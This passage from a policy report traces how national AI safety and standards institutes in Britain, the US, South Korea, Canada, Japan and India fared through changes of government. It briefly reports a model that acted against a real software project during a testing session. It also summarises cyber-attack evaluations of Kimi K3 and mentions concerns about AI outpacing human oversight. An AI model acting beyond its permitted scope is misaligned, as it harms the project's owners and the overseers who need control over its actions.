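| Wider effects on society | Societal impacts | Societal resilience |
| Bias and discrimination | The institute's own published test | Not among the six areas |

The institute lost one line of research and gained at least one. The loss may have begun before the institute was renamed, since the 2024 document already said future work on societal effects would concentrate on users' psychology and beliefs. Kyle said other programmes in his ministry dealt with bias, and mentioned one that supports new ways of reducing it. Supporting such work is different from testing a leading company's model before release, which no other part of the British government seemed equipped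 to do.

The AI Security Institute has continued to do work that fits its old name. In June 2026, its researchers published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, covering speech and text in five languages. The institute's *Technical primer*, published in November, explains how AI systems could come to build their successors with little or no human involvement.

It is harder to tell whether the new name protected the institute. No British minister was threatening to close it in early 2025, and the name did not stop the White House from interfering with its access to American models in September 2026. The name may have helped the institute win allies in the security agencies, but that benefit is unproven, and the institute lost one identifiable line of research in the change. It would have lost far more if ministers had used the occasion to end its work on loss of control,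 which they expressly kept.

### From Starmer to Burnham

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister on 20 July 2026, promising the biggest changes in forty years. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) identifies his main ideas as regional investment and moving power out of Westminster. Neither gave him an obvious reason to care about a laboratory for testing AI.

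Two trade groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, urged Burnham not to break up the science ministry. In a letter quoted in Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*, they argued that doing so would slow the work of the "world-leading AI Safety Institute", which had stopped using that name 17 months earlier. Burnham abolished the ministry anyway and moved the institute closer to himself.

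Sunak had created both the ministry and the institute in 2023, and both had survived the change of party. Their different treatment in 2026 probably reflects how easily Burnham could replace each one. As Dunlop pointed out, most of the ministry's functions went back to where they had been before 2023. No earlier body had run the institute's tests. Cavanaugh and Singer note that the institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and closing it would have put that access at risk.

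| | After the change of party, July 2024 | After the change of leader, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Bias dropped and crime added, after seven months | International standards and help for other countries added, after four months |
| Host | Unchanged | Moved to the centre of government within days |
| Director | Stayed for over a year | New director within about a month, replacing an interim one |
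| Minister | Peter Kyle, who had promised to keep the institute | Kanishka Narayan, who already knew it |
| Technical staff | Grew severalfold by August 2025 | Over 100 just before the change |

The change of leader disrupted the organisation more than the change of party had. But some of the disruption was already coming, since the institute had advertised for a permanent director in June. Narayan also provided continuity. Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) reported that Burnham promoted him from a junior post to a new cabinet-level one.

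On 22 July, two days after Burnham took office as prime minister, his government announced that it was moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. On 28 July, the institute's staff discovered that a model had acted against a real software project during a test. This gave Burnham a reason to regret the move, but he had just made it and could hardly blame his predecessor's institute without embarrassing himself, which may have helped the institute.

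### The letter of November 2026

The institute proved most useful to Burnham four months later. On Saturday 28 November, he asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research and how much the pace worried them. The next day the institute sent him its letter, which its website attributes to its new director, Henry de Zoete, and its chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell. On Monday Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

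Byrne (2026) published a transcript of his exchange with the prime minister in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the passages Burnham read out, the institute said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham then gave Sunak credit for founding the institute, which he called "a global asset that is really helping us".

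That remark may help protect the institute. A Labour prime minister had publicly praised a Conservative one for creating it, so each party would now find it awkward to attack the institute as the other's project.

Burnham used the letter to support his own policy. He set out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he wanted other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other governments.

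Those are large tasks for about 200 people, and the standards were due within weeks. If senior testers spend the winter drafting diplomatic documents, the tests may get worse.

The episode also shows how a cautious finding can sound more certain once a politician repeats it. Burnham told MPs that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript these are Burnham's own words, spoken between two quotations from the letter, but The Straits Times attributed them to the institute. Publishing the full letter the same afternoon let readers check what the institute had written. An institute that advises a prime minister in private lacks this protection and might later be blamed for a prediction it never made.

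The institute also became more closely tied to Burnham's policy. A later prime minister who rejects the Manchester Compact may believe the institute helped write it.

### South Korea, Canada and Japan

South Korea had the roughest transition of the four. Its institute opened on 27 November 2024, and six days later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December it voted almost unanimously for the AI Basic Act, which lists the institute's tasks. Lee Jae-myung's Democratic Party held the majority in that Assembly, so when Lee won the presidency in June 2025, his own party had already voted to put the institute into law.

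Lee wanted South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, and he appointed people from the technology companies Naver and LG to senior posts on AI. His government let the Basic Act take effect on schedule in January 2026 but promised companies at least a year's grace before it imposed fines. The institute kept its tasks, and its first director, Kim Myung-joo, stayed on for a time after the election. It also kept its international role, and Seoul hosted the international network of institutes in July 2026. It is unclear from this whether the institute's funding and staff grew or shrank in Lee's first year. Its host, ETRI, is so large that the small institute could lose people without any public announcement.

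Canada's institute opened in the same month as South Korea's, about eight weeks before Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. Mark Carney, also a Liberal, succeeded him in March 2025 and won an election in April. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister who launched the institute, became Carney's finance minister, which was fortunate for the institute because the finance minister oversees the federal budget.

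Carney also appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who soon said that the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. The institute still kept working, and in July 2025 it joined Britain's Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The institute had originally been promised five years of funding, so the new government did not need to make an early decision about it, though the promise did not guarantee its actual funding or staffing.

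Canada's institute came close to a harder change of government. In January 2025 the opposition Conservatives led the polls by about 20 points. If they had won, they would have taken over an institute that was a few months old, was not established in law, and was associated with a rival party.

Japan's institute has worked under three prime ministers since February 2024: Fumio Kishida, Shigeru Ishiba from October 2024 and Sanae Takaichi from October 2025. All three belong to the Liberal Democratic Party, although Takaichi governed with a different coalition partner. The institute's first head, Akiko Murakami, came from an insurance company and stayed on when Ishiba replaced Kishida. Ishiba's government passed the AI Promotion Act, and Takaichi's adopted the first national plan under it, which called for a stronger institute. The plan widened the institute's task, at least on paper, but it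 matters more whether its budget and staff grew to match.

### How they managed it

A body is more likely to survive a change of government if the next government has already voted for it or promised to keep it. South Korea is the best example, because the opposition helped write the institute into law before it took power. In Britain only one party founded the institute, but Labour's promise before the election had a similar effect. A director can't campaign for such promises, since civil servants must stay neutral. But ministers can invite the opposition to a briefing, and a legislative committee can ask the staff to give evidence in public.

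New ministers also need their own reason to keep the body. Kyle presented the institute as part of Labour's "Plan for Change", arguing that Britain could not enjoy the economic benefits of AI without dealing with its risks. Burnham presented it as a source of influence for Britain in the G20. The institute's tests changed little in either case. This approach works as long as ministers are describing work the staff already do. If they start to believe that the institute exists to promote growth, they will eventually ask it to do so.

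Britain's AI advisers have moved between governments unusually easily. Matt Clifford advised both Sunak and Starmer, according to UKTN (2025). Jade Leung joined the institute under Sunak, and the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* shows that she reported directly to Starmer while keeping her job at the institute. She then advised Burnham.

The most surprising case is De Zoete, who had worked for the Conservative minister Michael Gove and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. According to his official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he then led the founding of the institute as Sunak's adviser. Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) reported that Labour hired him as a part-time adviser in March 2026 and that a Labour MP who had recently been a minister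 welcomed the choice. He was running the institute five months later.

Advisers like these are valuable during a transition because they remember why earlier ministers made their decisions. By convention, British ministers cannot see the papers of a previous government from another party, so they have to learn those reasons from officials. A new prime minister may also find it easier to trust a test result if someone on their own staff vouches for it.

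The drawback is that a small circle ends up holding most of the jobs. The science ministry would not tell Trendall whether it had advertised de Zoete's advisory post or considered anyone else, and Clifford's later move to Anthropic led to a complaint in Parliament about a conflict of interest. A hostile government could easily describe such a circle as a clique. The advisers may also have benefited from the agreement between the parties rather than caused it, since a government that disliked the institute would not have hired them.

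Doing useful work in a new minister's first months probably matters more than any of this, though it depends partly on luck. Burnham took office just as models were becoming much better at hacking. In late November a cyberattack that probably involved AI forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and he already had an institute that understood such attacks. He told MPs that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since July. A body can prepare by having a short briefing ready on the day a minister arrives, with two or three findings that require a decision. The briefing should also say what the body doesn't know, because the minister will repeat its findings in public.

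### No hostile government yet

None of these transitions brought in a government that wanted to close the body. Labour had promised to keep the British institute, Lee's party had voted for the South Korean one, and the other four changes took place within a governing party. American agencies have been at greatest risk when the government was hostile to them, and the methods above have not yet been tested under that condition.

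Six survivals in six changes of leader are also weak evidence that these bodies are durable. If each change carried a one in five chance of closing the body, there would still be about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of six survivals. If only the two changes of party count, even a 50% risk each time would leave a 25% chance of two survivals.

The bodies are also young. The British institute turned three in November 2026, the Japanese one was a few months younger, and the South Korean and Canadian ones were two. Burnham had been in office less than five months by early December, so the effects of his reorganisation on staff and research may take another year to appear.

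Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029. If the Conservatives win, they will regain control of an institute that they founded and that a Labour prime minister has praised them for founding. Reform UK, a right-wing party that has never governed nationally, had no part in founding it.

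## The American centre under two administrations

The United States has had a kind of political transition that other countries have so far avoided. In 2024 the Republican Party promised to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Almost two years later, the institute that Biden's officials founded still exists, now under its third name, and its staff still test models, but its leadership and its freedom to publish have fared much worse.

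### An institute created by a department

The order, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and directed NIST to write guidelines on testing. It did not mention an institute. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute at Biden's direction that November, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

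Under its director, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute drafted guidance on how developers could keep people from misusing their models, for example to make weapons. SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 companies, sent her its comments in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), and the institute released a second draft in January 2025. In late 2024 the institute also published results from tests it had run with its British counterpart on an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1.

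Two weeks after Trump won the 2024 election, the institute announced TRAINS, a task force to study what AI models could mean for national security. Its members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. This gave several agencies a reason to want the institute to continue, shortly before it needed their support. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the task force was still growing in May 2026.

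When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, developers no longer had to report their tests. The institute stayed open because a commerce secretary had created it, and ending it would have required another decision by a secretary. Three days later Trump told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to drop whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI. Kelly left in February. The administration did not announce its plans for the institute until June.

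### The mandate of 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the department's statement, although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. He kept its tests for national security risks, but only for "demonstrable" risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. He did not mention the risk of a model escaping its developers' control, which the British institute treats as a separate subject.

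Most of the new tasks Lutnick gave the centre concerned rival countries. It was to compare American models with those of adversaries, follow the international competition in AI, and check foreign systems for backdoors or covert foreign influence.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, added to this work by directing the centre to study whether leading Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". It also directed the centre to work with AI and cybersecurity companies so that emergency response plans would cover AI system failures, a task that Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted to colleagues in *AI Incident Management*.

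The Trump administration distrusted the phrase "AI safety" but had its own uses for the people who worked on it. In September 2025 the centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026), its chief of staff listed five areas of focus: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign conditions for the adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. Biden's officials had founded the institute to test American models, and only secure deployment comes close to that purpose.

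The White House became more interested in that testing in the spring of 2026, as models grew better at hacking. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to government tests of their models. They joined OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed in 2024, bringing the total to five developers. Later in May the Commerce Department removed its description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. The removal does not necessarily mean the agreements ended, and the centre was reportedly still testing new models in July.

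### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. The White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had called it a "supply chain risk". The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time.

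The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell reported that Burns was still going through the paperwork for new staff when the department chose someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The two accounts could easily describe the same four days, but they disagree about who made the decision and whether Burns had really started. Both rely largely on unnamed people.

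His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). In April, however, a department spokesman had introduced him simply as the centre's next director and said he had the "scientific leadership" it needed.

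NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre. The Commerce official said Raman had already spent several weeks reviewing candidates, but the centre still had no permanent director on 8 November.

### What the centre can still publish

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed a week earlier. The officials included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account.

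Under that order, companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. Trump assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to measure models' hacking abilities in a classified process. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed a new group was getting work the centre already did.

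The new group was not obviously better prepared. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump. The NSA has far more expertise in hacking than the centre does, but its work is mostly secret.

The centre still published some work after the reported order, although later accounts often describe it as having stopped altogether. The table lists its main publications before and after the order, mostly from NIST's news and guidance pages.

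| Date | What the centre published | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024, January 2025 | Two drafts of guidance on preventing misuse | Advice to developers |
| November and December 2024 | Tests run with the British institute | American models |
| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek's models | Chinese models |
| Early 2026 | Draft guidance on automated tests | Advice to evaluators |
| May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese model |
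| After 16 June 2026 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the British institute | Chinese model |
| October 2026 | Guidance on incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Advice to developers |
| November 2026 | Draft guidance on measuring "uplift" | Advice to evaluators |

At least two assessments of Chinese models came out after the reported order. The administration may have made exceptions for them, or it may have required approval for each report instead of banning them all. The assessment of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, would have been especially awkward to suppress because the British institute had done half the work and could have published it alone.

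That assessment is also good evidence that the centre's testers could still do their job. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, the testers gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

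The second test was The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The results were preliminary, but officials had them within a week of the model's release and before anyone could download it.

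The centre does seem to have stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, though Trump's own plan had assigned it that subject. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, cited reports that the centre's latest evaluations no longer covered either topic.

The larger gap concerns American models. The centre's last published tests of a specific American model in the table date from December 2024, so this gap began well before the June order. The centre may have found a great deal since then and told the developers privately. However, Transformer looked at the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with three of their 2026 models and found several weaknesses credited to the British institute and none to the American centre.

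The centre has continued to publish guidance, some of it to carry out the tasks set in 2025. Cihon, who works at the centre, gave his talk on AI incidents in May 2026. In October the centre and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might do something nobody told them to do. The tenth is to share information about such incidents with the public.

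### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican, was among the first to object to the June order. In a letter on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open results helped American researchers and made businesses aware of unsafe Chinese models. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency and the centre to work together.

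Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, asking him to justify the leadership changes, the removal of the company agreements from the website and the block on reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked how the department would assess Chinese models without a permanent director at the centre, and requested answers by 1 September. Khanna wrote that Fall, like Burns, had been "ousted", but the department had confirmed only that Fall resigned.

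Neither man could force an answer with a letter. Khanna was the senior Democrat on a committee that Republicans controlled, and no law required the centre to publish anything. The Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and their committee chairs could then demand documents and call officials to testify.

### Closer to the White House

The centre's second renaming was part of a wider change in government terminology. On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next day. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and kept almost exactly the same tasks.

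A more important change may have been under way since the spring. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the news site The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run the centre six months earlier. That would have been in April, the month Burns was removed.

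Budd's June letter fits that timing. He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, even though Lutnick's department formally runs the centre. Budd evidently thought the two advisers could decide what the centre published. The letter doesn't prove that they were already in charge, since he also wanted to discuss the president's executive order.

The Associated Press reported a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Neither this account nor The Information's includes confirmation from a named official, and it is not clear whether anyone has physically moved.

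The arrangement soon lost one of its two supervisors. On 20 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that Trump was replacing Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. She needs Senate confirmation, and until she gets it, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will also run the cyber office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). If the centre's officials still report to that office, they now answer partly to the head of American intelligence.

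### The Super Intelligence Force and the Accord

Clayton was already in charge of the president's AI policy. In early October Trump made him head of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The report should be due around the beginning of February 2027. The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its job is to coordinate the agencies and deal with the companies, so it will need test results from somebody else.

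It also oversees the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on them for four of its goals, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

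By 31 December, each company is to have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Deadlines in January cover standards for companies' internal controls and reviews by their boards, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

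The auditors may have daily access inside a company, so they could find problems that the centre has no time to look for. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor. If OpenAI's auditor reported that a model was safe and Google's reported that a similar one was not, the White House would need its own people to work out whether the models or the audits differed. The centre is the obvious place to find them, although the administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

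The centre is also writing the kind of methods auditors will need. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on measuring how much more people can do with a model than without it, such as how much it helps a novice trying to make a toxin. The public can comment until 22 February, more than seven weeks after the auditors are supposed to be in place, so the first audits will probably use whatever methods each auditor prefers.

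### Politicised, or better connected?

Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy. Others thought officials closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money.

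The events of June 2026 support the hopeful view. Before the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have tested a model only days before it went offline. But Transformer described the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listened to, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The centre's results hardly mattered. Its independence from the White House had not given it any authority there, and three officials with regular access to the president's advisers would probably have had at least as much influence.

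The critics' strongest evidence is that the White House has already interfered. If the Journal's sources are right, one of the two officials who were to supervise the centre had told it to stop reporting on models. The White House also reportedly removed a qualified director because of where he used to work. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change because they can't compare what the centre found with what the White House was told.

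Britain also moved its institute closer to the head of government in 2026, but readers could check Andy Burnham's statements against the institute's published letter. Publication therefore seems to matter more than how close an institute is to the head of government. The American centre would have the same protection if it could publish a summary, without the secret parts, of each test it reported to the White House. Otherwise, its officials may gain influence but be unable to show that they used it honestly.

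The centre is small and could lose people it can't spare. If three of its most senior officials moved to the White House and the director of NIST ran the centre part-time, few people would be left to plan tests, check results and train recruits. Congress has also yet to approve the funding increase that the administration requested.

### What its supporters protected

Since January 2025, the centre has survived both a president from a rival party and one party's control of the presidency and Congress, two conditions that Lewis linked to closures. A single case over less than two years is weak evidence, but the centre did have supporters who would have lost something if it had closed.

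Members of both parties in Congress kept funding the centre, and some tried to give it a legal basis. Budd valued its warnings about Chinese models, and Khanna wanted more of them. AI companies could deal with one office on testing instead of half a dozen agencies. OpenAI called for a stronger centre days before the reported order to stop publishing, according to Gizmodo. The security agencies gained a partner with technical staff they would have struggled to recruit themselves. Because the centre had a new name and new tasks, Lutnick could present it as his own and did not need to abolish it to break with Biden.

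These supporters had less reason to defend the centre's leadership and reports. A company gets its own test results whether or not they are published, and it may prefer that rivals and customers never see them. The NSA can read the centre's unpublished findings. Both can work with the centre's technical staff even when it has no director.

Outside scientists, smaller businesses, state officials and foreign institutes need the reports most, because they have no other way to learn what the centre found. But they have much less influence in Washington than OpenAI or the NSA. Budd spoke up for them, but the administration could ignore his request with little consequence, because no law required the centre to publish and nobody would lose money if it didn't.

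## Governments that have built little, and the alternatives open to them

The American centre still employs people who can test a new model, even if it can't publish most of what they find. Most governments employ nobody who could test one. Some have announced an institute but been slow to staff it, and others have never announced one.

### Grading 24 countries

The broadest recent comparison, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), assesses how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI by 31 August 2026. It comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that runs events on internet policy. Its researchers searched public documents for answers to 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it had a national AI strategy. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and graded each country on every indicator as S (the highest),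 A, B, C or D, but did not combine the grades into national scores or a ranking.

Two of the indicators cover public bodies and their resources. One measures whether a country has a coordinating body for AI policy, a regulator with legal powers and a national AI safety institute, and what the coordinating body and regulator have produced. The other covers permanent bodies or posts, rules for the government's own use of AI, and dedicated budgets, including money earmarked for a safety institute.

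Each grade requires a particular combination of answers, and having an institute counts for little. A country can get an A on the first indicator without an institute if it has a coordinating body and a regulator that has issued guidance, while a country with only an institute gets a C. On the second indicator, a country can get an A without a dedicated budget if it has a permanent body, rules for officials' use of AI and, for example, a training programme for civil servants.

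The researchers say that a country graded S or A has "relatively stable arrangements".

| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries graded S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Coordinating bodies and regulators | More than half |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | More than half |
| Safety research | Nearly half |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
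| Sharing risk information across borders, and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Control over how companies deploy AI | About a fifth |

In discussing the results, they give no share for the indicator on permanent bodies and budgets. They attribute the uneven results on research and testing to the need for specialist teams, accumulated tools and steady investment. That seems right, since a government can adopt an international standard in a few months with the officials it already has.

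The grades are a less reliable guide to evaluation bodies than they appear. None of the 130 questions is about the number of technical staff, so a country could still get a "yes" for an institute that had lost all its testers. Published test results count in a country's favour whichever domestic institution produced them, so a government that tests nothing can get a good grade from tests run by AI companies. France, Germany and Italy get credit for EU laws. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, so a government with a poor website may look less prepared than it is.

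The graders' affiliations also matter, because China was one of the 24 countries graded. The writing group came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference organisation. The Beijing institute has its own safety benchmark, and having one counts in a country's favour. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, but also the British Standards Institution and several European researchers, and one of the project's leaders works at Cambridge. The researchers published their rules, so others could repeat the grading, and there is no sign that they skewed the broad shares in the table.

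Eight of the 13 high-income countries on the list joined the international network as founding members in their own right, and none of the 11 poorer ones did. Kenya, which is not on the list, is the only founding member that is not rich. The other five high-income countries on the list, Germany, Israel, Italy, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, do not have their own seats, though Germany and Italy take part through the EU. Money evidently helps, but many governments that could afford an institute have not built one. Diplomacy also affected who joined, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

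### India's institute

Indian officials have described their institute as planned, then as established, and later as still awaiting its formal creation. In December 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that it had consulted companies, academics and civil society about the institute's scope. The following month, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced that the institute "will be set up" under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme. By May 2025 an IndiaAI call for partners said the institute "has been established".

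In February 2026 the government's Press Information Bureau listed the institute among "new institutions" that India was establishing. In March, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as already at work. On 1 October the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported on 7 October that Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, had 13 safety projects in place and planned to add more after the institute's "formal constitution". The institute had first been announced 20 months earlier.

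India has a programme of research projects and an institute that exists mainly on paper. The government had chosen some of the projects, on explaining and auditing AI systems, by December 2024, before the institute existed. The researchers work for partner universities, companies and agencies. Under the 2025 call, each partner was to set up its own "cell", and the institute would divide the work among the cells. It is unclear how many people work at the institute itself. The contact address for applicants' questions was the email of a fellow at the IT ministry.

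Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the time of Shrivastava's remarks that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. The government has made faster progress with committees. The IT ministry has set up a group of ministries to coordinate AI policy, which takes officials' time but requires no laboratory. But even policy papers have been slow. On 8 October the IT minister promised a consultation paper within a month, and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that it was late.

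The government's priorities are a likelier explanation than a lack of money. An institute on the Canadian scale would cost about $7 million a year, and when the minister announced India's institute, he also said that more than 18,000 AI chips were available for Indian users. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, noted that India's AI summit in February emphasised farming, health care, public services and financial inclusion, whereas other countries talked about the most advanced models.

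An opinion article in ThePrint blames the form of the state that India inherited at independence, which was designed for administration. It contrasts India with Israel, which put a leader with a military-technical background in charge of its national AI directorate. The argument is consistent with the delays but can't fully explain them, because India has built technical organisations before, including a space agency that has landed a craft on the Moon.

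### Kenya, Germany and Spain

Kenya joined the international network without an institute of its own. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that Kenya was the only African member and says the others already had institutes, though Australia had not yet announced one. Membership gives Kenyan officials a place in discussions of how to test models, but it doesn't provide staff to do the testing.

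Its main legislative proposal would not do so either. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a 2023 bill that would create a society for robotics and AI and require licences for these technologies. Critics thought the bill was too narrow and its enforcement too weak.

Germany and Spain have chosen to supervise AI without an institute that tests the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so national authorities mostly deal with particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications. Spain created a new agency for this in 2023. Germany's 2025 draft law gave most of the work to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulated telecoms and energy.

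This is a sensible division of labour if the European AI Office can do its part. But the office is thinly staffed, and Germany and Spain have few testers to lend it. France organised its laboratories into an institute despite also being in the EU, though it has a stronger interest in the subject because it has a leading developer, Mistral.

### Why they have not built

A government whose country has no leading AI developer has less bargaining power with AI companies. It can't threaten new laws where a company has its headquarters, and the company gains little by giving it early access to a model. Still, Singapore and Australia have funded institutes without having a leading developer, so this disadvantage need not stop a determined government.

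The shortage of specialists is more serious in poorer countries. Okolo and Raji describe universities without advanced computers or specialist teachers, and foreign companies that recruit the best graduates. They add that cities such as Bangalore, Johannesburg and Lagos are becoming centres of AI work. India's difficulty, then, is probably persuading specialists to work for the state. Kenya would also have to train more of them.

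Australia's institute costs about $5 million a year. Kenya could find that sum if its leaders made it a high enough priority, but they would have to justify the spending over other needs on a continent where, according to Okolo and Raji, only 37% of people use the internet.

A minister might also reasonably decide that other countries' tests are good enough. Once the British institute has published a finding about a model, officials in Nairobi can read it for free, and repeating the test would teach them little. This is the strongest reason for a small country not to build its own institution, but the British testers may not check whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili or Hindi. And if every government reasons this way, the world will depend on a few bodies for public tests, and those bodies may stop publishing, as the American centre has for American models.

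### Using other governments' tests

The cheapest alternative to an institute is to use what the network's members share. Britain's free testing software, Inspect, lets a small team run the same tests as a large one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that such tools would survive changes to the British institute, but gives only partial credit for this, because a tool doesn't give anyone the authority to act on its results.

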